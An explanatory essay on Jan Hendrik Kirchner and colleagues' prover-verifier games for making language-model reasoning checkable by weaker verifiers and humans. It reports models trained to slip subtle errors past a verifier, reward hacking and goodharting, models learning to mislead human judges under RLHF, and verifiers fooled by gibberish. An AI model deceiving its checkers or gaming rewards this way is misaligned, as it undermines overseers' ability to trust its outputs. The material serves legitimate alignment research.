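# Jan Hendrik Kirchner's case for legibility as an alignment goal

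## What legibility means and why Kirchner argues for it

Legibility is an idea in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. An output is legible when the reasoning behind it is clear enough for a checker to spot any error in that reasoning. Language models now solve problems that most of their users cannot, so users often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one that looks similar. One response is to train models to give answers that are both correct and easy to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and several co-authors have argued for this, most fully in a July 2024 paper.

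Kirchner came to alignment from neuroscience. On the forum LessWrong, where he posts as Jan, he introduced himself as a doctoral student in computational neuroscience at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt. He later joined OpenAI's Superalignment Games team, part of the company's program for keeping superhuman AI under control, and he now works on alignment at Anthropic, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Jan Kirchner*. He and Yining Chen contributed equally to the 2024 paper, which dates from his time at OpenAI, so the argument is as much Chen's as his.

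A large language model produces text one small piece at a time, and it does better on hard questions if it writes out its working before it answers. Researchers call that working a chain of thought. In the 2024 experiments, which used grade-school math problems, the chain of thought is a few lines of arithmetic. Developers improve such models with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Qualities that the rule doesn't score may get better or worse by chance. Scalable oversight covers methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided, and Kirchner and his co-authors offer their training method as a candidate.

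### The argument

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, do not number their premises, but the argument comes apart into four of them:

1. People cannot rely on an answer that they cannot check.
2. Training a model only for correctness makes its answers harder to check.
3. A weaker model can stand in for the human checker.
4. Training a strong model against that weaker model also makes its answers easier for people to check.

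Kirchner concludes that developers should make checkability, a measurable stand-in for legibility, a training target. Answers are checkable if a given checker accepts the correct ones and the incorrect ones cannot fool it.

Only the claim about reliance is purely conceptual. Kirchner and colleagues support it with a comparison to courts, which people ask to explain and support their decisions in clear written opinions. A verdict without an opinion might be right, but the losing side would have no reasoning to challenge. The comparison is fair, but the premise as worded is too strong, because people routinely rely on things they can't check, such as a pocket calculator or a pharmacist. They rely on a track record instead, which requires someone who could tell, at least afterward, whether earlier answers were right. For the systems that worry alignment researchers, there may be no such person.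 A narrower version of the premise still holds. When nobody can check the answers independently, the reasoning is the main thing left to inspect. Inspecting it also helps people work out when *not* to trust a system, a task the paper mentions in its first sentence.

Training a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder to read, because the grader checks only the final answer and gives readable and unreadable solutions the same reward. Kirchner and colleagues found that a model trained this way began to solve each question several ways within one solution, and later produced text that was largely unintelligible but still ended in the right number. People with little time made nearly twice as many errors when judging heavily optimized solutions as when judging less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's public summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model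 outputs* (2024). This evidence comes from one family of models on one set of easy problems, so it doesn't establish that correctness training always has this effect.

Kirchner and colleagues want people to be able to check a model's answers, but they give three reasons for using a weaker model as the checker. First, models already help to judge the outputs of other models, which scales better than relying on people alone. Second, researchers can vary the gap in computing power between the model that writes solutions (the prover) and the model that checks them (the verifier), and see how legibility changes. Third, when human feedback on very advanced systems runs short, answers that a weaker verifier can check may at least be somewhat easier for people to check too.

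These are good reasons to try the substitution, but they are not evidence that it works. A small model might miss errors that any adult would catch, or reject sound solutions over quirks of style. The substitution also assumes, as many scalable oversight methods do, that judging an answer is easier than producing one. A sudoku, for example, is hard to fill in but quick to check. Kirchner and colleagues liken their setup to NP, the class of problems in complexity theory whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If a task's answers are not easier to judge than to produce, a weaker checker is of little use, however clearly the stronger model writes. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, also start from the premise that the more capable models become, the more it matters that less capable systems can check them.

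Kirchner and colleagues report that, in their experiments, solutions that were more legible to small verifiers were also more legible to people, and errors that were harder for the verifiers to detect were also harder for people to detect. They write that they found this surprising, and with good reason, because the reward includes no human judgment of clarity. The argument depends heavily on the premise that legibility to small models carries over to people. That premise connects the procedure to human oversight, and of the four it could most easily have turned out false.

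Someone could accept all four and still reject the conclusion, because making a model legible can reduce its accuracy. In the 2024 experiments, the checkable model was less accurate than the model OpenAI trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. There is much more reason to accept that loss when someone must act on an answer with no other way to check it than when they can verify it by other means.

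OpenAI also sees the method's reduced reliance on human demonstrations and human judgments of legibility as an advantage for aligning future superintelligent systems without direct human oversight. But Kirchner and colleagues say explicitly that they eventually care about legibility to humans, and the method leaves people out of training until they read the finished model's output. If training more capable systems to be legible to small models failed to make them legible to people, nobody inside the training process would be in a position to notice.

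### What counts as legible

In the paper's informal definition, an explanation is legible if humans, or another system that people trust, can understand it well enough to spot any possible error. Legibility therefore depends on who is checking. The word "any" sets a very high bar, since a checker who catches most errors still lets some through. Kirchner described a similar asymmetry in a forum comment, posted as Jan, about attempts to break the safeguards on AI models, where the defender has to prepare for every possible attack but the attacker needs only one that works. The paper's experiments accordingly use approximate versions of the definition, on the grounds that neither models nor people will be perfect checkers.

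One of OpenAI's published sample problems helps show how legibility differs from correctness. Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The task is to find the father's age, which is 45. A model that replies only "45" is correct, but its answer isn't legible, because a reader would have to solve the problem themselves to check it.

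The researchers rewarded the model, in one of its two roles, for incorrect solutions that looked right. One of these solutions restates the ages in good order, works out Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15, and concludes that the father is 75. It reads as smoothly as a correct solution, but the multiplication by five comes directly after the statement that Shawna is *three* times as old as Aliya, so a careful reader can catch the error. A solution that said only "Shawna is 15, so her father is 75" would be just as easy to read but would give the reader less to check. Text is legible if any faults in it are easy to find, which is different from being fluent, or easy to read. Fluency can even work against legibility, because smooth writing invites skimming.

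Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish legibility from explainability, which is a more serious rival. An explanation in this sense describes how the model actually reasoned, whether well or badly, and can be arbitrarily complicated. Legibility requires only that a checker can verify the solution on the page, however the model reached it. In the court comparison, a judge may have decided on instinct and found her reasons later, but an appeals court can still test, without knowing what she was thinking, whether the reasons in her opinion support the ruling.

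Kirchner and colleagues note that correctness and legibility can exist without each other, and that in high-stakes settings correctness matters more than understanding. That ranking seems right for a math problem but less so for alignment as a whole, where part of the worry is about systems with aims of their own. A system with bad aims could produce a correct, fully checkable proof that reveals nothing about those aims. Kirchner and colleagues also warn that direct training pressure on a model's chain of thought could make the model more likely to hide its intent. Although legibility protects people from wrong answers, other methods have to deal with bad motives.

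### Code, faces and machine-checked proofs

The paper's example of an illegible answer is code that sorts a list, of the kind a superhumanly capable but poorly aligned AI might write. Kirchner and colleagues adapted it from the bitonic sorter, which compares and swaps elements in a fixed pattern so that many comparisons can run at once. The code is efficient, but a reader who doesn't know the method can follow each swap and still have no idea why the list should come out in order.

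Sorting is a fairly easy case because anyone can run the program and look at the result. But tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try, so a line that misbehaves on one rare input could pass many of them, and the author in this scenario may not be on the reader's side. Legibility also depends on who is checking. A specialist in parallel algorithms might quickly recognize the pattern and see that it is sound, but the same code would be illegible to most of the people who would use it. Anyone who trains a model for legibility has to decide which of these readers it should write for.

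Recognizing faces poses a different difficulty because there is no reasoning to lay out. Most people recognize a friend immediately, but hardly anyone can explain how they tell the friend from the friend's cousin. Kirchner and colleagues list this as a limit of their approach, which suits domains where people can justify conclusions in ordinary language. A second friend can still confirm the name at a glance. A stranger would need a labeled photograph, because a description of the jaw and eyebrows might fit the cousin just as well. Training a model to justify such answers in words would probably produce fluent filler, which is worse than no explanation if it makes people more confident.

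The hardest case for the definition is a proof that a computer can check and a person cannot follow. On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. Maier (2026) reported in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published no paper with the argument. He released it only as source code for Lean, a language in which mathematicians write every step of a proof explicitly enough for a program to check.

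The AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean code. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Human readers are much further behind. In *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he couldn't "produce anything readable anyway" and puts the written version at 60,000 pages. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

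The proof is about as legible as anything could be to the programs that check it, and the paper's definition allows for "another trusted system" in place of a human. It plainly isn't legible to a person, yet mathematicians are right to rely on it. This is a difficulty for the premise that people cannot rely on what they cannot check. The premise has to be revised to something like the claim that people need either to check an answer themselves or to have good grounds for trusting whatever checks it for them.

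Even then, people still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they have in mind. Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard raised this as his first question in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena about how to interpret claims that a theorem has passed Lean's checks. He gave a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks fine but fails when *a*, *b* and *c* are zero, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. A proof checker can't detect that someone has proved the wrong theorem. Of 290 results that OpenAI had released in October with Lean code attached, Buzzard counted around 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. This was less of a risk for the Riemann hypothesis, because its statement was already in Mathlib and experts had vetted it. The part that has to be legible to humans shrank from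 17 million lines to a short statement.

Some mathematicians and computer scientists think this concedes too much. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, were writing about OpenAI's October release, two days before Alpöge's, but their complaint would cover both. In their view, a theorem becomes credible when people read it, criticize it and absorb it into their shared work, and proofs that nobody understands pile up into "a sterile repository of dead logical artifacts." This is a reasonable point about what mathematics is for, but it mostly fails as an objection to legibility in Kirchner's sense, because he and his co-authors want readers to be able to catch errors, and a reader can do that without learning anything new about prime numbers.

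The Riemann proof also has unusually good checkers. They apply fixed rules, and the Lean and Mathlib communities point out that two of them are mathematically guaranteed, assuming set theory, never to accept a false proof. Nobody has a program like that for legal arguments or medical recommendations. A person or a trained model has to check those, and a convincing enough wrong answer can fool either.

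## How a model is trained to be checkable

A convincing wrong answer can fool a trained verifier, so Kirchner and colleagues deliberately produce such answers and train the verifier on them. One large model, the prover, plays two roles. In both, it earns reward for solutions that the small verifier scores highly, but the solutions must be correct when it plays the helpful prover and incorrect when it plays the sneaky prover. The researchers hope that training against the sneaky prover will make the verifier miss fewer errors, and that the helpful prover will then have to write clearly to get a high score.

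### Completeness and soundness

Write x for a problem and π(x) for the solution that a prover π gives, including its working and final answer. The verifier v gives that solution a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. Kirchner and colleagues count a prover as checkable by a verifier if two conditions hold:

- Completeness: for every problem x, π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
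- Soundness: for every problem x and every prover π′ from the same model family, if π′(x) is incorrect, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Neither completeness nor soundness is much use alone. A verifier can satisfy soundness by rejecting everything, and it can satisfy completeness by accepting everything as long as the prover is always right.

A grading program counts a solution as correct if its final answer matches the known one, and ignores the working. If a solution reached the right age for Shawna's father through two mistakes that cancel out, the verifier would be trained to accept it. The formal definition is therefore looser than the informal one, under which a reader could spot any error. The researchers also concede that checkability may not capture everything people want from legibility.

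Kirchner and his coauthors require soundness only against provers of the same family, rather than against every possible text, because they want to know whether one system can trust another of a known size, architecture and training. A verifier that is sound against today's prover is therefore not guaranteed to be sound against a more capable one.

The experiments use looser versions of both conditions. The helpful prover has to be right most of the time, and the verifier has to accept most of its correct solutions but few of the incorrect solutions that a limited search finds.

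Kim and Lee object that this version of completeness mixes checkability with correctness, since a model could get some problems wrong and still give checkable solutions to the others. Their objection seems right, because under the 2024 definition a prover that fails a hard problem counts as less checkable even if the verifier catches the failure.

### The original game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game that this method adapts. The paper borrowed its setting from interactive proofs in complexity theory, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited but trustworthy verifier. In the paper's game, the prover always argues that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and the verifier earns reward for getting the answer right. The two cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete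 when it is no.

In one test, the verifier had to decide whether a ten-by-ten image contained a blue plus sign but could see only part of the image. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus. When there was no blue plus, it sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejected it. A verifier that had trained only with a cooperative prover failed completely once the researchers optimized a prover to fool it.

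Anil and colleagues also found that the game has the right equilibria when the verifier commits to a rule before it sees the problem and the prover then adapts to that rule. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information. If the verifier sees the problem before choosing its strategy, it can settle on the answer and ignore the prover. Kirchner and his co-authors also have the verifier commit first, but they change the task. Their verifier judges written solutions, and their prover is told which side to take.

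### One round of training

The prover and the verifier both come from the GPT-4 family and start with light training on written mathematics. The researchers took a standard set of grade-school problems with known answers, added 100,000 synthetic ones, and gave each model a different half so that the two never train on the same problem.

Each round begins by training the verifier to score correct solutions higher than incorrect solutions to the same problem. In practice its scores, written V, can be any number. A pair of scores implies a probability that the verifier has ranked the pair correctly, σ(V(correct) − V(incorrect)), where the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If the correct solution scores 2 and the incorrect one scores 1, that probability is 73 percent, and training raises it. In the first round, all the solutions come from the untrained prover. Later rounds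 mix in solutions from every earlier round's prover, half correct and half incorrect.

Then the prover trains by reinforcement learning against the new verifier, with a prompt that assigns it a helpful or sneaky role. The sneaky prompt introduces a "dishonest mode" and requests a subtle flaw, supposedly as a study aid. It includes a warning about negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. In the main experiment, a round ends when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. Those solutions are added to the next verifier's training data. Nothing else carries over, because both models restart from their original weights.

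The problem about Shawna's father, who is 45, illustrates how the errors change. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly works out that Shawna is 9, but then multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. OpenAI explains that once solutions like this are in the verifier's training data, the same trick stops working and the prover has to find another. By round 3, it produces the solution discussed earlier, which ends in 75. The multiplications are correct, but the first uses the wrong number, so a checker that tested only the arithmetic would pass it. These are two hand-picked samples, but they fit the paper's broader finding that early sneaky solutions often contain several obvious mistakes, while later ones have increasingly subtle flaws.

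Kim and Lee reproduced the loop with small open models, a Llama 2 prover and a Qwen2 verifier. Training was too slow until they made the task easier, partly by giving the sneaky prover the correct answer to avoid. They stopped in round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. As in the original, the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall partway through a round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this happens because the two roles share one set of weights.

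### How the reward works

For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions in one role. The main reward rule subtracts the batch's average score from each solution's score. If the helpful prover writes four solutions and the verifier scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1, the average is 0.5, and subtracting it leaves 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5.

| Verifier score | Score minus average | Reward if correct | Reward if incorrect |
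|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

For the sneaky prover, the last two columns swap. Any solution that scores at or below the average earns −1, whether or not it is correct. A helpful prover therefore loses more for a correct solution that scores 0 than for an incorrect one that scores 1, which seems perverse when the method is meant to produce correct answers.

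The researchers put convincingness ahead of correctness because it made training work better. This probably helped because a sneaky prover loses only 0.5 for a correct solution that is slightly more convincing than average, but loses 1 for obvious nonsense. Training therefore pushes it to sound like a good solver before it starts slipping in errors.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried the more natural rule, which puts correctness first. A solution that fits the prover's role earns its verifier score, and any other solution earns −2. Under this rule, the sneaky prover quickly learned to be wrong but took longer to become convincing. The number of training steps it needed to fool the verifier should have risen from round 1 to round 3, but it fell. The researchers think the two roles drifted into different writing styles. To check, they trained a very small model to tell helpful solutions from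 sneaky ones. Under the main rule, the model did this almost perfectly by the end of the first round but was close to guessing in the last. Under the correctness-first rule, it could easily tell them apart throughout.

That is a serious problem because most sneaky solutions are wrong, so a verifier can score well in training by recognizing the sneaky style without checking the arithmetic. Anil and colleagues warned in 2021 that a verifier can look accurate because it has picked up on the prover's "tell."

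A third version dropped the roles and rewarded the prover for the verifier's score alone. The researchers call it "goodharting," after the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. They trained the prover for high scores until fewer than a fifth of its answers were correct, then gave the results to the next verifier. The verifiers became harder to fool in this way, but they did not always get better at resisting provers trained with the other two rules. There was no good evidence that the solutions became easier for people to judge. The researchers did not tune every version thoroughly, so the comparison somewhat favors the main rule.

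### What the theorem covers

The 2024 paper also includes a theorem that connects the game's Stackelberg equilibria to completeness and soundness. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, the other responds as well as it can, and neither then has a reason to change. The theorem applies when the verifier leads and a prover can be any function from problems to solutions. A verifier and a helpful prover are then part of such an equilibrium exactly when they satisfy completeness and soundness.

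One direction is simple. If both conditions hold, the verifier makes no errors, the helpful prover already gets the top score, and the sneaky prover gets 0 for any wrong solution it tries, so none of them can do better by changing strategy.

The other direction starts from an equilibrium, where the verifier's error is known to be zero, so the sneaky prover's wrong solution must score 0. No other wrong solution can score higher, because the sneaky prover would then switch to it and the game would not be at equilibrium. A similar argument proves completeness.

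Kim and Lee, who prove a closely related theorem, explain that the verifier's error should be zero because a perfect classifier exists and the verifier can choose it. This is true if the verifier can be any function, but it may well be false for a small model that researchers chose because it is weaker than the prover.

In an extreme case, the verifier is so weak that it has to give every solution the same score. The helpful prover's best response is then any correct solution, and the sneaky prover's is any incorrect one, so half of the solutions the verifier sees are correct. Under cross-entropy, a standard penalty for errors, the best score it can give is 0.5. No player can do better by changing its strategy, so this is an equilibrium, but it satisfies neither completeness nor soundness. Anil and colleagues avoid the problem by explicitly assuming that some allowed verifier is complete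 and sound, but for a small model on a hard task, that assumption is what one would want to test.

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge other gaps between the theorem and their experiments. Language models are random and can't represent every function, and nothing guarantees that training will reach an equilibrium. The theorem also requires every solution that fits the prover's role to earn more than every solution that doesn't, and their main reward rule breaks this condition, as a counterexample in the table above shows.

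Hammond and Adam-Day showed a further weakness of the original protocol in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024). The prover sends one message, and the verifier must decide without asking questions. The 2021 proof that equilibria match valid proof systems also requires that the verifier never accept a false claim. These two restrictions limit the protocol to problems in NP. If the verifier may make some errors, an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. In their counterexample, one true case can be much more common than the others. A verifier that minimizes its average loss then concentrates on getting that case right, even if it often accepts false claims as a result.

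The counterexample doesn't apply directly to the 2024 method, where the verifier judges solutions instead of answering yes or no, but the underlying problem remains because that verifier also minimizes its average loss. If it can't be perfect, it may achieve the lowest average by neglecting a rare type of problem, and a sneaky prover can exploit even one such gap. Hammond and Adam-Day propose letting the verifier ask questions over several turns and penalizing its worst-case loss instead of its average. In theory, this extends the protocol from NP to PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, which most theorists believe is a much larger class.

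They also tested several protocols on a practical task. GPT-4o-mini, the verifier, had to judge whether a Python program met its specification, and GPT-4o was the prover. Every protocol, including the single-message one, did modestly better than a verifier trained alone. The protocols with questions gained the most, about 11 percent.

### How small the verifier can be

The theorem can't establish whether a small model can check a task, so Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's size, measured by the computing power used in its initial training relative to the prover's. Training went much the same way when the verifier had used between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing power.

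At 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak, barely readable provers. One answered the question about Shawna's father with a long run of filler about "useful notations," stated that Aliya "is 3 dollars," and gave 385 as the answer. When the prover and verifier were the same size, the prover was accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool from round to round.

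The researchers suggest plausible reasons for both results. A very small verifier may be unable to check the work at all. When the verifier closely resembles the prover, the sneaky prover can more easily predict its weaknesses. But they tuned the mix of training data only at 1/1,000, so poor settings could explain some of the failures elsewhere.

If the range of verifier sizes that works is relative to the prover, verifiers will have to grow as provers do, but human readers can't. With a sufficiently capable prover, a person might end up like the smallest verifier, rewarding text that no longer makes sense.

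### How hard the verifier is to fool

Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The verifier may have been improving, or sharing weights with the helpful prover may only have been holding the sneaky prover back. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers that played only the sneaky role, one kind for each of the three reward rules. These attackers also took longer against verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, none of them beat a verifier with 1/100 of the prover's compute within 8,000 training steps. Against weaker verifiers with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute, two of the three kinds of attack still worked until round 4.

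In another test, this time without attackers, the researchers mixed equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the helpful prover and checked whether the verifier's highest-scored solution was correct. Later verifiers gave a correct solution the highest score more often. Because the mix was always half and half, this improvement can't simply reflect a better prover.

Such gains are not automatic. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that a trained verifier for math answers became more vulnerable as reinforcement learning went on, and the model it was grading learned to fool it with gibberish and empty symbols.

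Still, the attack results fall well short of showing that the verifiers are sound. They measure how much training an attacker needs, and an attack that fails after 8,000 steps might succeed after 20,000. All the attackers also used reward rules from the same study. The researchers call these tests far from complete and say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover in the family. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) sets a stricter standard for using a model as a checker, which the 2024 verifiers don't meet. It requires a limit on the model's chance of passing a false claim that holds for every strategy a prover might use, because good average performance can hide systematic failures.

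The method also produces a model that is good at writing wrong solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using it to generate subtle errors for training models that critique other models' work. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that training powerful systems to mislead a weaker verifier could also lead to the manipulation of people.

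## What the human tests showed and what checkability costs

Kirchner and colleagues trained the helpful prover to convince a small model. To test whether people could check its solutions too, they gave paid contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution to a grade-school math problem.

### The main study

The solutions came from the starting model, from the helpful prover at the end of each round, and from a comparison model trained only to get answers right. Where possible, the researchers took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem from each model. Each of the 75 contractors judged an even mix. The study produced 15,983 judgments, and the researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. Contractors worked for at most four hours, which limited practice and fatigue, and never learned which of their judgments were right.

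Contractors had to judge the whole solution without a calculator or scratch paper, and to overlook clumsy language. In one sample task, the solution calculates the total weight of a container holding five animals. Its answer, 260 pounds, is right, but one line states that "the pink frog is a green toad," and it adds six numbers through a long string of partial sums. Most adults could solve this problem themselves in a few minutes, but in 45 seconds they have to depend on the written solution.

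Contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI's figure of nearly twice as many errors comes from this comparison. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where readers most need to catch mistakes.

Some of that fall may have little to do with clarity. The correctness-only model's solutions grew longer during training, until they hit the length limit at about 8,000 steps, and a long solution is hard to check in 45 seconds even if it is clearly written. The choice of problems may also have contributed. In each round, about a third of the problems were dropped because the model's 128 attempts were either all correct or all incorrect. A more accurate model gets more of the easy problems right every time, so the problems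 left for its judges would tend to be harder.

The helpful prover did better, with contractors judging its solutions faster and more accurately from round to round, until they did as well as they had with the starting model's. Over the same training, the prover's own accuracy rose about half as much as it did under correctness-only training, according to OpenAI. Kim and Lee put the final scores at 60 percent for the helpful prover and 80 percent for the correctness-only model. Combined with OpenAI's figure, those scores would mean that the starting model scored about 40 percent.

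The improvement in legibility that the paper's title refers to is relative to the correctness-only model and to earlier rounds. Compared with the starting model, the method kept legibility about level while the model got better at math. That is still useful, because training for correctness alone made legibility worse. The result also suggests that legibility doesn't depend only on length. In OpenAI's published samples, the starting model solves the problem about Shawna's father in two short sentences, while the round 5 prover restates each fact before using it, which makes its solution longer to read but easier to compare with the question.

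### Errors meant to deceive

The incorrect solutions in the main study were ordinary mistakes, and none came from the sneaky prover. The claim that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch rests on an earlier pilot, in which ten contractors had a minute for each solution. They judged the solutions round by round over a month, starting with the earliest. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

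The contractors' accuracy on sneaky solutions started fairly high and then fell. Practice would normally raise accuracy, so it may have hidden part of a real decline. But fatigue alone could have caused the whole drop, and because everyone saw the rounds in the same order, its effect can't be separated from a real decline. The finding that solutions got no easier to judge when the researchers rewarded only the verifier's score is also weak, because it comes from the same pilot.

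GPT-4's ratings of short passages from the sneaky solutions offer some independent support. The worst passage in each solution kept scoring very low while the average rose, so the later errors were confined to smaller parts of otherwise sound text. But GPT-4 could still find those errors, and its ratings are weak evidence about what a hurried person would miss.

This gap in the evidence matters because legibility also depends on whether incorrect solutions can fool the reader. The main study provides good evidence about honest mistakes but little about deception. If the pilot's result is real, it supports the premise that legibility to small models carries over to people. It would also be bad news for human readers, because they aren't trained on each new trick as the verifier is.

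### What 45 seconds and one dataset can show

The time limit makes an easy task hard enough to reveal differences between solutions, so the study is a fair test of which solutions a busy person can check more reliably. It is much weaker evidence about problems beyond the reader's ability. Checking a proof in an unfamiliar field may require years of training rather than another minute, and clearer writing can only partly make up for that. Grade-school problems also have fairly standard solutions, as Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge, so readers know roughly what a good one looks like.

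In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied harder material, but with small models as the readers. They collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models on competition math, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. They gave two weak models longer and longer opening portions of each chain and recorded how often the models then reached the right answer.

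More accurate models tended to write chains of thought that helped the weak models less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th out of 12 for helpfulness. Kimi K2 Thinking was a clear exception, ranking third in accuracy and first in helpfulness. Helping a reader finish a problem is different from helping them find an error. Roytburg and colleagues report that their measure somewhat predicted how well weak models could verify solutions in math and logic, but was less predictive for questions that depend on facts.

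### Why not reward human approval?

Rewarding the answers that people approve of, which might seem a simpler way to get answers they can check, risks rewarding wrong answers that look right, since these can be easier to produce than correct ones. Developers already do something like this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually by training one model to predict human ratings and using its predictions to reward another.

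Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two tasks. People had three minutes to judge answers to questions about long stories, or ten minutes to judge computer programs. After the models were trained with RLHF, people's approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, but the outputs were barely more correct. People also accepted wrong outputs more often, by about 24 points for the stories and 18 for the programs. Some wrong answers included invented evidence, and some programs had become less readable.

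Later work weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model that supplied the rewards never received the stories. Under those conditions, a model is much more likely to learn to give persuasive answers than correct ones. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the story experiments with full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and they no longer saw reward hacking, where a model earns more reward without doing the task better.

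The rerun doesn't fully explain the original result. When the critics shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy fell to near chance, yet the reward hacking did not return. They did not repeat the human study. They also found cut-off text in the programming task, but would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect there. In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues stand by their claim, arguing that cut-off text is common in practice and that real judges often can't read a long source either.

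Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The "goodharting" version of the prover-verifier game created the same incentive. The main method reduces this incentive by also taking correctness into account, but that requires problems with known answers.

### The legibility tax

The term "legibility tax" adapts an idea from Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2024 paper. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Leike defined an alignment tax as any additional cost of aligning an AI system, and divided these taxes into lost performance, development costs, and delays before release. The post doesn't discuss legibility, but the gap between 80 and 60 percent is a performance tax.

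Leike also suggested measuring a performance tax by the extra computing power an aligned model needs in use to match the unaligned one. If it always has to make two attempts and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. Kirchner and colleagues report the loss in accuracy instead, which leaves open how much extra computing power would make up for it. It might take fairly little, since their method also produces a verifier that could choose among several attempts. Leike thought that even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, but that a far higher one could be acceptable for AI systems doing alignment research.

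Kirchner and colleagues think their estimate may be too pessimistic. In their experiments, the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its justification to the reader. Useful working can include false starts and shorthand that make for a poor explanation, so requiring legibility may have limited how well the model solved problems. They could also have stopped training the correctness-only model earlier, when it was less accurate but more legible, though they knew of no principled way to decide when.

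Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that some loss is unavoidable. They trained three small models on grade-school math, either for correct answers alone or to imitate worked solutions. In two of the three, training only for correctness made the chains of thought harder for other models to follow. The third, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on how far a model drifts from human language limits the reward the model can earn.

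The proof is weaker support for a legibility tax than it sounds. It measures drift from human language over the whole output, including the final answer, and people sometimes give wrong answers. A model that always wrote perfect textbook solutions would almost never give wrong answers, so by this measure it would have drifted very far. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers and that they have not established how steep the trade-off is in practice. They cite more direct evidence from the developers of DeepSeek-R1, who found that a penalty for mixing languages made the model's reasoning more readable but hurt its performance.

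### One model to solve and another to explain

If the tax arises because one text has to both solve the problem and be clear to the reader, it should shrink when two models split those jobs. Kirchner and colleagues proposed having one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and a second rewrite its working for the reader. Kim and Lee tested this idea.

They first trained a solver, based on Llama 2, only for correct answers, and then left it unchanged. A translator, based on the same model, received the problem and the solver's working and learned to rewrite them for the small Qwen2 verifier. The translator had to keep the solver's answer in its faithful role and argue for a wrong one in its sneaky role. The experiments ran for eight rounds and used 16,000 problems from an enlarged version of the grade-school dataset. Half of the problems were for the solver and translator, and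 half were for the verifier.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0 percent of the time and the translator 56.9 percent. Kim and Lee's single-prover version of the original game reached 22.3 percent, and the untrained model 9.6 percent. Separating the solver from the translator therefore removed almost all of the legibility tax in this experiment.

That is less impressive than it looks because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The translator did so on 99.8 percent of test problems. The single prover also had no separate space to reason before it wrote its solution, which Kim and Lee concede could be another main cause of its low score.

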